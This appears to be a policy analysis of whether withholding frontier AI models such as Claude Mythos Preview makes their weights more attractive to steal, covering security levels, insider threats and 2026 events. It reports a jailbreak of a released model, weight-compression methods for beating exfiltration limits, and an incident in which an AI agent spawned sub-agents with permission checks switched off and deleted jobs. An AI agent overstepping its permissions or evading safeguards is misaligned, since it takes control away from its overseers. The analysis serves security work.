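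*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that stolen internal models could bring China "long-term technological parity". Some internal models automate research or write training data, so a thief could use them to build the next generation of models. The article also warns that Chinese companies could distill a stolen model into smaller ones, as DeepSeek did with its own R1, to get around American chip controls and undercut American prices.

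That would make the model less expensive to run, but also somewhat less capable. To maintain parity, the thief would also have to match the developer's next model, which it doesn't have. So the argument for long-term parity depends mostly on models that help with research.

### Research models and fast progress

A hacking model is useful until something better comes along or its targets improve their defences. A model that speeds up AI research leaves behind discoveries that its owner keeps. If the stolen model makes research $m$ times as fast for the $G - T$ months in which it beats the rival's own, the rival gains about

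$$(m - 1)(G - T)$$

extra months of progress. With research 1.5 times as fast, 3 months of use gains 1.5 months and 8 months of use gains 4. The rival keeps that progress after the stolen model is out of date.

The rival doesn't necessarily close the gap by 4 months, because the developer has been using the same model for longer and may have replaced it with a faster one. If both sides' research speeds up equally, the theft only stops the rival from falling further behind. Delaney and Acharya think China could do better because it can build power plants and data centres quickly. They also think a stolen research model could tip the balance of technological power. But research also requires chips for experiments, and chips are China's main shortage.

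They also point out that companies have a strong reason not to sell such a model, since selling it would help their competitors catch up. This makes it harder to test whether withholding a model invites theft. If developers withhold the models most worth stealing, spies will try harder to steal withheld models even if withholding itself makes no difference.

Fast progress makes each stolen model obsolete sooner. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by estimating the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. When Delaney and Acharya wrote in August 2025, that length was doubling about every seven months for the best models. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the length more than doubles during a four-month theft, compared with growth of about half at the earlier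 rate.

The effect of faster progress on the return from theft depends on whether both countries speed up or only the leader does. If both progress twice as fast, each month of lead is worth more, but the rival closes a 7-month gap in 3.5 months, so a four-month operation is too slow to be worth starting. If only the leader speeds up, perhaps because it has a research model that it doesn't share, the rival takes the same time as before to match any given model. A stolen model is then useful for just as long, but it is further behind the leader when the thief gets it.

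In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025 about AI taking over AI research, China steals a model called Agent-2 from an invented American company but doesn't steal its successors. In an online discussion, a participant who had worked on the scenario called this choice a toss-up and gave two main reasons for it. The company and the US government could quickly make another theft harder and slower, and because China was only two or three months behind through 2027, a second theft would gain it too little to be worthwhile.

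In the scenario, copying out the next model would have taken more than three months, so a thief only two or three months behind would gain nothing from it. A successful theft can make the next one less worthwhile by narrowing the gap. If a four-month operation leaves the thief four months behind, and the thief stays that close, another four-month operation gains nothing.

The argument depends on the second theft being slow. Another participant thought China probably would have stolen a later model as well, because developers were moving towards smaller models and a thief might be able to compress them further. That would make them faster to copy out. If copying took only two weeks, even a two-month lead could be worth stealing when AI was improving that fast.

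### Does China want the best model?

A wide gap gives a state little reason to steal if it doesn't need the best model. Lohn argues that the United States and China have different goals in AI, and warns Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on the frontier. In this account, American companies want the most capable AI regardless of cost, hoping it will replace much human work and improve itself, while Chinese companies want the widest reach and compete with cheap, good-enough models. The models they give away take business from American companies and reduce the influence the United States would have as the world's supplier.

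China's own policies partly fit this view. The government blocks American AI services, and as of April 2026 China hadn't bought any of the advanced chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. It seemed willing to accept a shortage to build up its own chip industry, perhaps because it feared being cut off in a crisis. In the formula, such a country has a low $v$, so even a 12-month gap wouldn't make theft very attractive.

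Events since April have weakened Lohn's argument. Moonshot's K3 competed with the best American models at some tasks, and Z.AI is training a model with about 3 trillion parameters, which it would have little reason to do if a good-enough model were sufficient. Theft could also help a company compete on price, because the company could distill a stolen model into a cheap product without paying to develop the original. The argument is also mostly about companies. A military hacking unit has more use for the best model, which is one reason Lohn thought China's motives for theft were growing.

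### What East Germany gained by spying

The best measurements of what a state gains from stealing technology come from the Cold War. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants sent from the West. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), an early version of their study, describes 189,725 entries from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, each with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM".

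They used the keywords to assign the entries to 16 industries. They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, meaning its output from a given amount of labour and capital, in both Germanys. They checked whether the productivity gap narrowed over the three years after more stolen information came in, controlling for patents, the initial gap, and lasting differences between industries.

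According to *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without East Germany's industrial espionage. If East Germany was at 30% of the West German level, for example, it would have been at 26% without the spying. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality stolen items.

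The Stasi might have targeted industries that were going to catch up anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. So Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at information from informants who were already active in 1970, and at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave a larger effect than their main method. They also checked 18 other developed countries, which didn't receive the stolen information, and found no clear sign that those countries caught up with West Germany when the Stasi collected more information.

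Spying helped most where the gap was small. In the early version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson split the cases into four equal groups by how far East Germany was behind West Germany. The effect was about six times as large in the group with the smallest gap as in the group with the third-smallest, and it was too small to distinguish from zero in the group with the largest gap. They suggest that engineers who were nearly level could use the information, while those far behind could not.

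This seems to contradict the timing formula, in which a wider gap makes theft more valuable, but the two describe different kinds of theft. The Stasi mostly collected know-how, which East German factories had to turn into products, whereas stolen weights are ready to use. A wide gap should therefore increase the return on stealing weights, if the thief has the chips to run them, while a narrow gap should increase the return on stealing training methods. China's developers are close enough to the frontier to use those methods.

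Glitz and Meyersson also tested something close to the argument about withholding, and found that spying had about the same effect whether or not an industry was relatively open to imports. If spying replaces trade, it should have been worth more in industries where East Germany could import less. Their measure of openness is rough, because it compares imports with output and doesn't use the West's actual lists of banned goods. Know-how and imports may also work better together, since a stolen process is less useful without the machine it was designed for. East Germany's effort to make a one-megabit memory chip, for example, required embargoed goods as well as far more spying than its earlier projects, according to OODA Loop.

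The spying also did harm at home, because industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents. OODA Loop reports that Meyersson told an interviewer espionage is "a way to keep up" and not a way to lead the world. A Chinese developer that relied on stolen models might similarly neglect its own research, though a model that helps with research could have the opposite effect.

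The embargo may still have affected how much East Germany spied. Glitz and Meyersson describe the country's industrial espionage as largely a response to Western trade restrictions, which grew tighter after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. The inflow of information rose steadily from 1979 to a peak of 15,658 items in 1988. Reagan's tighter restrictions can't have started this rise, because it began two years before he took office.

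## Is a withheld model harder to steal?

A withheld model is probably harder to steal, though perhaps not by enough to stop the most capable states. In the earlier example, withholding a model doubled what a rival stood to gain from stealing it, so the chance of success would have to halve to offset the increase. Whether it falls that far depends on how the thief would have got in. Withholding closes routes through the machines that serve customers, but not routes through the developer's own staff and computers.

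Anthropic expects the motive to steal its models to grow. A blog post about its latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the closing of legitimate routes as one reason its weights will become harder to protect. Stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to use the model without safeguards, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Withholding a model goes further than these measures because it ends access entirely.

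### What withholding removes and what it leaves

To sell a model widely, a developer has to put copies of the weights on many servers. In February 2026 Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, both directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each cloud has its own staff, buildings and software. An online post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a developer's weights cannot be safer than the companies that host them. (The RSP is Anthropic's safety policy.) A model kept for internal use needs fewer hosts, although the developer may still rent the computers used to train it.

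| Where a thief might get in | Released model | Model shared with partners | Model used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds that serve customers | Often several | Sometimes | None |
| Connections to the public internet | Necessary | Necessary, for fewer users | Avoidable, at a cost to researchers |
| Training clusters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff who can copy the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
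| Contractors and suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users' accounts | Answers only | Answers only | Staff accounts only |

Most employees who use a withheld model every day pose little threat to its weights. They send requests and read answers, just as customers do, and RAND notes that most uses don't require free access to the weights. The main threat comes from the smaller number of employees who can copy the weights, and from intruders who can impersonate those employees.

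Training clusters are harder to watch than this suggests. In an incident Anthropic disclosed in August, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents, so the company found out only because of the damage. It thinks the deletion was a mistake and has since added controls. A spy who took over such an agent would have tried to avoid noticeable damage.

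A developer that withholds its best model usually still sells others, so an intruder can still enter through its public connections. Withholding a model makes it harder to steal only to the extent that the developer keeps its weights away from the systems that serve customers.

If the two sets of routes are independent, the overall chance of theft is

$$p = 1 - (1 - p_c)(1 - p_d)$$

where $p_c$ is the chance of success through the systems that serve customers and $p_d$ is the chance through the developer's own staff and systems. Suppose both are 5%. The total is then 9.75%, and closing the customer routes entirely cuts it to 5%, or about half. But if $p_c$ is 2% and $p_d$ is 8%, the total falls only from 9.8% to 8%, and the rival has more reason to attempt theft than before. The real split isn't public.

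Withholding a model may not add much to the cost of trying to steal it, either. RAND points out that a state with an established hacking programme has already paid for most of its tools and can reuse them, so one more operation costs far less than starting from nothing.

### How well do developers protect their weights?

RAND's 2024 study drew on interviews with 32 experts and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal a model's weights. It defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop.

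| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

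SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the target is for the attacker. A leading state can run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. If withholding a model makes it one of those few targets, the developer needs SL5 to keep it as safe as SL4 did before.

Leading companies are well short of either. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts them at roughly SL3. Anthropic designed its current protections to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, and says it can't yet defend against states that use new chains of software flaws. In August it added that no leading developer could defend against such states.

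Even SL3 may overstate Anthropic's security. RAND's definition of SL3 includes protection against insiders, but Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Those are the insiders a foreign agency would most want to recruit. But Anthropic has adopted at least one SL4 measure, which allows only approved software to run on employees' devices.

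The article argues that companies should protect internal models better than the ones they sell, because the internal ones may be more capable and may lack safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework partly matches this recommendation. It requires extra protection during development for models with the most dangerous capabilities, whether or not OpenAI releases them, but gives few details.

RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. Its design for SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers. A developer could keep a withheld model on such a network, which is hard to do with a model it sells, and this may be the greatest security benefit of withholding.

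Developers have been slow to isolate their models because isolation gets in the way of research. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company planned to list, by mid-May 2026, what an isolated research environment would need, then moved the date to September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, though without the matching physical security, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

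Standards are also at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a first version of requirements for data centres. For now, a withheld model is likely to have SL3 protection or slightly better, which may well stop criminals but probably not a determined state.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights makes them somewhat harder to steal. Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so copying out several terabytes would take a long time and be easier to notice. A developer that withholds a model can set a stricter limit, because fewer people need the model's answers.

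Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Ten million users would receive 300 gigabytes a day, so a three-terabyte model would be as large as ten days of normal traffic. If the developer withheld the model and 5,000 employees each received a hundred times as much text, they would receive 15 gigabytes a day in total, and the same model would be as large as 200 days of traffic. The numbers of users are invented, but the gap between a public service and an internal one could easily be this large.

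Compression weakens the limit. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could shrink a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. A factor of 16 would cut the time needed to copy them out from 200 days to 12.5, close to the ten days that the released model took without compression.

A shorter transfer also gives the defender fewer chances to notice it. If monitoring has a chance $q$ of catching the transfer each day, the chance that it goes unnoticed for $d$ days is

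$$(1-q)^d$$

If $q$ is 2%, a thief would have less than a 2% chance of getting through 200 days, but a 78% chance of getting through 12.5 days.

These figures make theft look easier than it is because they leave out the work of reaching the unencrypted weights, which is a large part of the difficulty. Brown and colleagues tested their main result on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model, although they found signs that larger models compress better. The thief would also have to retrain the compressed copy to restore its quality, which takes chips and time, though far less than training a model from scratch.

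Some of the experts RAND consulted thought limits on network traffic were extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. That harm matters less for a withheld model, which has no paying customers to slow down. But these limits don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

Brown and colleagues preferred a hidden watermark in the weights to the other defences they studied. The watermark lets the developer prove where a stolen copy came from. It raises the expected penalty, $L$, without making theft harder, and only if someone outside can examine the copy. It therefore does little to deter an intelligence agency that runs the model on its own computers.

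### Withholding in secret and in public

A rival won't try to steal a model it has never heard of. If it learns of the model late, it has less time to benefit from a stolen copy before its own models catch up. Rivals learn from an announcement like Anthropic's for Claude Mythos Preview that the model exists, what it's good at and who has it.

But secrecy doesn't help much against intruders who are already inside the network and can look around. It's also hard to maintain. Information about Mythos Preview, for example, got out in March 2026, earlier than Anthropic intended.

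Regulators and the public have good reasons to want safety reporting, but it can also show spies what models a developer has. In February 2026 Anthropic stated that none of its internal models was more capable than Opus 4.6, which was on sale. A foreign agency could conclude that Anthropic had no better model to steal. In August the company disclosed a stronger model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

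A secret model may also be less well protected. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that some internal models never go through the tests that would show they need stronger security. A developer that announces a dangerous model knows it is dangerous and can ask its government for help protecting it.

Publicity probably attracts attackers sooner than it improves defences. A state can reassign hackers within weeks, while RAND thought the measures needed to stop the most capable states might take five years to develop. A developer that plans to announce a withheld model would do better to strengthen its security first.

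### Would a single Western project be safer?

A similar question comes up in a debate about whether Western countries should combine their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Hadshar and Davidson examine the question in the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

Hadshar and Davidson think that one project would be harder to steal from than several. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably help from the American government. But China might try harder to steal from it, and might start earlier, before the defences were ready. The number of security systems depends on the number of projects, but the number of people and buildings depends on the projects' total size, so a large enough project could have more weak points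 than the several it replaced. They don't claim to know which effect is stronger.

They are more confident that a single project would keep the weights from weaker thieves. Better security would prevent many groups from stealing the weights, but China has the skill to keep trying and would have the strongest motive. The same is probably true of withholding a model, which could stop a criminal gang but leave a capable state more interested in stealing it than before.

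One reader objected online that the note compared a more capable single project with less capable separate ones. The reader argued that at equal capability the incentive to steal is the same and the single project has better security, so theft should be less likely. The reader thought that seeing the American government put everything into AGI might change China's behaviour, but preferred to call this "motivation" rather than "incentive". One author of the note accepted the change of wording but still thought that incentives could differ at equal capability, because the decision to centralise would give China more reason to believe that AGI was decisive and that the United States meant to dominate.

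The reader is right that combining projects doesn't by itself change what a given model can do, but it may change what China believes the model is worth. A public decision to withhold a model can have a similar effect on that belief.

The reader's objection is weaker against withholding. Even if the model's capability stays the same, losing access worsens a rival's alternative to theft, $A$, so its incentive to steal rises whatever it believes about American intentions. A single project might also have this effect. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to offer the rest of the world less access to advanced AI, because it would have no competitors pushing it to sell.

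### More weight on insiders

When a developer closes the routes through customers and public servers, a spy has to rely more on insiders. If the model is also more valuable to steal, it becomes worthwhile to spend longer recruiting an employee, or to get an agent hired and wait. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planted job candidates among the methods a state might use, and the experts it consulted agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

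Some experts said the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Withholding the model could make this cut easier, since the developer no longer needs engineers to keep it running for customers on several clouds. But the researchers who improve the model would still need to work with it.

Another defence is to require a second employee's approval before anyone can access the weights, as Anthropic does. A spy then has to recruit two people, or one who can get a colleague to approve a request that looks routine. The company also aims to have central records of all its important AI development by January 2027, with AI systems checking them for suspicious behaviour by staff. Until then, a careful insider is more likely to go unnoticed.

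Companies can do less about the penalty for theft. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important measure they considered. Several employees of a firm that sells security testing to AI developers co-wrote the paper, but this recommendation is for governments and does little for the firm's business. A credible threat of retaliation would raise $L$ for every theft, including those that rely on insiders.

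Neither of the best-known thefts from leading American AI companies involved the weights of a leading model. In 2023, an outsider took details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messages. Linwei Ding, convicted in January 2026, was an insider at Google, but many of the files he copied were about AI chips. Those files may have been as useful as a model to China, which is short of chips.

Both thieves took things that exist whether or not a model is on sale. The cases therefore can't show that withholding a model attracts spies, but they do show that withholding it doesn't protect those things. In a later report, RAND explains that a company can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but its research insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

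### The public record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, and no developer or government appears to have confirmed one in the year since. In the most relevant incident, contractors used Mythos Preview without authorisation but didn't take its weights.

Weights have leaked, however. RAND knew in 2024 of one definite leak of a leading model and possibly a second. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a model it had given to an early customer had leaked.

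Both models were withheld from ordinary customers, and both leaked after the developer gave the weights to outsiders. A partner that can only send requests to a model has no copy of the weights to leak. So a developer that wants to share a withheld model should keep the weights on its own servers, even if the partner would prefer to run a copy.

No foreign state was behind either leak, but the lack of a confirmed state theft is only mildly reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. A state that stole a leading model in 2025 or 2026 might still be using it without the developer's knowledge.

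## What happened when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, explained how dangerous it was and declined to sell it. The months that followed are a rough test of the argument that withholding a model changes the value of stealing it. Anthropic has confirmed most of the main dates, but the claims that outsiders and foreign states gained access to the model come largely from unnamed sources.

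### The launch in April

The public learned about Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, because Fortune found details of the model in a database that Anthropic had left open (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but kept it from general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic said that it hadn't deliberately trained some of these skills and that they had come from general improvements to the model. Other developers could therefore expect to produce models with similar skills without trying to.

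Anthropic let organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, use the model under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the number of initial partners at about 50. They shared $100 million of free use, after which Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated.

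Anthropic's own examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The partners' results are better evidence because the partners weren't selling the model. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total. A foreign government could learn a good deal about the model from these figures without stealing it.

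### Outsiders on the first day

Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat began using Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary, one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, the supplier of training data. They kept using the model but didn't attack anyone with it.

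Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and it had found no sign that the incident affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic's August risk report describes what was probably the same incident. An access path stayed open for several weeks, and outsiders could have reached Mythos Preview through it for about two of them, according to the summary of the report in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights.

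None of these reports connects the group to a state. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune, without offering evidence, that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. His reasoning is somewhat plausible, because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and a spy needed only one of their accounts. But the Discord group succeeded partly because one member already worked for a contractor. A state could also recruit such a person, though the incident doesn't show that any state did.

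### The request in Singapore

Later in April, a representative of a Chinese think tank also openly pressed Anthropic's officials for access to Mythos, and they refused. The request came at a closed-door meeting between Americans and Chinese in Singapore, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The meeting was a "Track 2" dialogue, meaning unofficial talks that often prepare the way for formal ones. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report, adds that the exchange alarmed the White House's National Security Council.

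American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. If so, the Chinese government wanted Mythos enough to ask an unfriendly company for it. But asking involved almost no effort or risk, so the request is weak evidence of how much risk China would take to steal the model.

### From 50 partners to general sale

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Many of the organisations supplied power, water, healthcare or communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Lindner had already warned that every addition to the group made a leak more likely.

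In the same announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers were among them, a theft that began that day and took four months would have given China two to eight months of benefit before its own developers caught up. A thief in a hurry would have had a reason to start immediately, but a slower intelligence service might have done better to wait.

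Anthropic also wrote that nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with what it called its strongest safeguards ever. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before. The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

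On the same day, a small number of Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. From then on, Anthropic was withholding certain skills, mainly in hacking and biology, more than a whole model. A Chinese company that could get a Fable account through the grey market could use or distill most of its other skills, though not easily. *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) reported that experts expected the restrictions to hinder Chinese developers, even after Anthropic softened its enforcement plan in response to a backlash from AI researchers.

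### The American ban

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes' notice (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

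The government acted after Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to point out software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Sacks's account, Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls.

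Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it wanted its product back on sale, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. The result suggests that this jailbreak gave foreign hackers nothing new.

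The next day, Semafor published another explanation from one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Semafor couldn't establish which organisation this was, how it had got in or how the White House had found out. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

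Both statements could be true, since officials may have had a suspicion they didn't share. But keeping it from Anthropic would have been odd, because the company could have searched its records for the intruder. A ban on foreign users is also a strange response to a covert group, which was already breaking Anthropic's rules if it was in China.

Semafor reported only that the Chinese-linked group had accessed Mythos, but Nolan wrote that Semafor had reported the group using the jailbreak Amazon discovered. That jailbreak worked on Fable 5, which anyone outside the excluded regions could buy, so Nolan's version would mean the group misused a released model rather than getting into a withheld one.

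### How the ban ended

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change and said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 had already been on sale in June, so Moonshot had a few more days to distill it for Kimi K3 than the 15 days its employee joked about.

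Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The company promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Its account of the settlement focuses on jailbreaks and doesn't mention China. That is mild evidence that Chinese access wasn't the main issue, though a company is unlikely to want to publicise a suspected breach that the government hasn't made public.

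The ban also cut off America's allies, who had been paying customers. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others could unplug any infrastructure they controlled. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety regulation ahead of building competitive AI. These politicians wanted to raise $A$, the next-best alternative in the earlier formula, by having better models of their own. That doesn't require spying, although no politician would have proposed spying in public.

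### Chinese reactions

ChinaTalk translated the first Chinese responses in April and found "slightly-grudging esteem" in the technology press, with few people loudly doubting Anthropic's claims about the model. Some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI", partly because Amodei supports export controls, but programmers there like it. An article in GeekPark, a technology outlet, defended Anthropic's decision, arguing that people would prepare only if they knew about the threat, but that releasing the model could set off a catastrophe. An anonymous security researcher told another outlet that Mythos mattered more because it could let unskilled people carry out attacks than because it was a better tool for experts. The researcher thought giving large companies a head start was sensible.

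Others thought the restriction was good business. Founder Park, a GeekPark offshoot for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic warning the world that dangerous hacking AI was coming, then collecting "protection money" from companies that wanted Mythos to defend them. Cyber Zen Heart, a well-known technology account, accepted that Anthropic was worried about safety but also saw the launch as a statement about pricing power.

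Anthropic's next decisions fit the harsher version poorly. It put the Fable version of its next model on general sale about nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and by November it was charging about a third of the price it had planned in April for Mythos. A company profiting from scarcity would have been slower to do either, unless competition forced it to.

Founder Park also nearly made the argument about withholding. It predicted that once developers stop selling their best models, companies that are behind won't be able to distill those models and will struggle even to find out how they work.

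Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC were more worried about defence. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws, but Chinese security firms were not part of Glasswing. They would have to find and fix the flaws on their own, leaving their customers exposed for longer. China therefore had a defensive reason to want the model, or at least its list of flaws. The disadvantage shrinks when the maintainers of open-source software publish a fix, because Chinese users can install it too. It lasts longer for software used only in China, which Glasswing's members have little reason to check.

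The view that Anthropic was exaggerating came mainly from outside China. Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Lindner wasn't sure how much of the danger was real, and a commenter on ChinaTalk's article thought Anthropic was spreading fear before going public. Mozilla's 271 flaws make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the skill. In any case, a state decides whether to steal a model based on what it believes about the model, and Chinese officials seem to have believed the warnings.

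By August these officials feared that the United States could use Mythos as a weapon against China, and they questioned why Anthropic denied them access for normal purposes. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says that Beijing was drafting countermeasures, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted against Chinese ones, but had no immediate plans to use them. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* points out that sanctions would barely hurt Anthropic, which doesn't operate in China.

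At the end of the month, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused Claude of covertly monitoring its users. The account often signals official thinking. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that it made the AI talks planned before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September conditional on proof that American AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. If such rules made American developers publish more about their closed models, China would learn some of what it wanted to know without spying.

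### Who can use Mythos now

Access has widened since the summer, but it still depends on vetting. In October, Anthropic invited security teams to apply for one of three levels of access, all of which included Mythos 5.1, then the newest version (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The current version, Mythos 5.2, is open to vetted security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On 30 November, Anthropic added verified security teams in American government, who use it through a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for public-sector work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*, 2026).

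Ordinary customers get Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos with safeguards. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so a customer who wants help with most research loses almost nothing. Someone who wants to break into computers loses a lot more, although Mythos is less exceptional at this than it was. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 90%, while Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model on general sale, scored 81% when Anthropic switched off its safeguards. Customers can't switch them off, but a thief with the weights could, so a spy who wants a hacking model has reason to steal Opus 5.5 as well as Mythos.

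### What the argument predicts

If withholding a model makes it more attractive to steal, a state that wants it can be expected to start with the easiest and safest methods. It would first ask for access, then look for an unauthorised way to use the model, perhaps through a partner's account. It would try to break in and take the weights only if those attempts failed.

| Predicted step | What happened in 2026 | Strength of the evidence |
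|---|---|---|
| Asking for access | A Chinese think tank representative asked in Singapore | The New York Times reported it; American officials believed Beijing had approved |
| Unauthorised use | A Discord group used Mythos Preview through a vendor | Anthropic acknowledged an exposure, but nothing links the group to a state |
| Unauthorised use by a state | A China-linked group may have accessed Mythos | One unnamed source told Albergotti |
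| Breaking in for the weights | No theft of Mythos's weights in the vendor incident | Anthropic said so; a theft elsewhere could have gone unnoticed |

There is good evidence that someone from China asked for access to the model in Singapore, and that a Discord group with no known connection to China gained access to it. The group did so on launch day, almost certainly before the request. A state's loss of access also doesn't explain why a few people in a chat group wanted to try the model.

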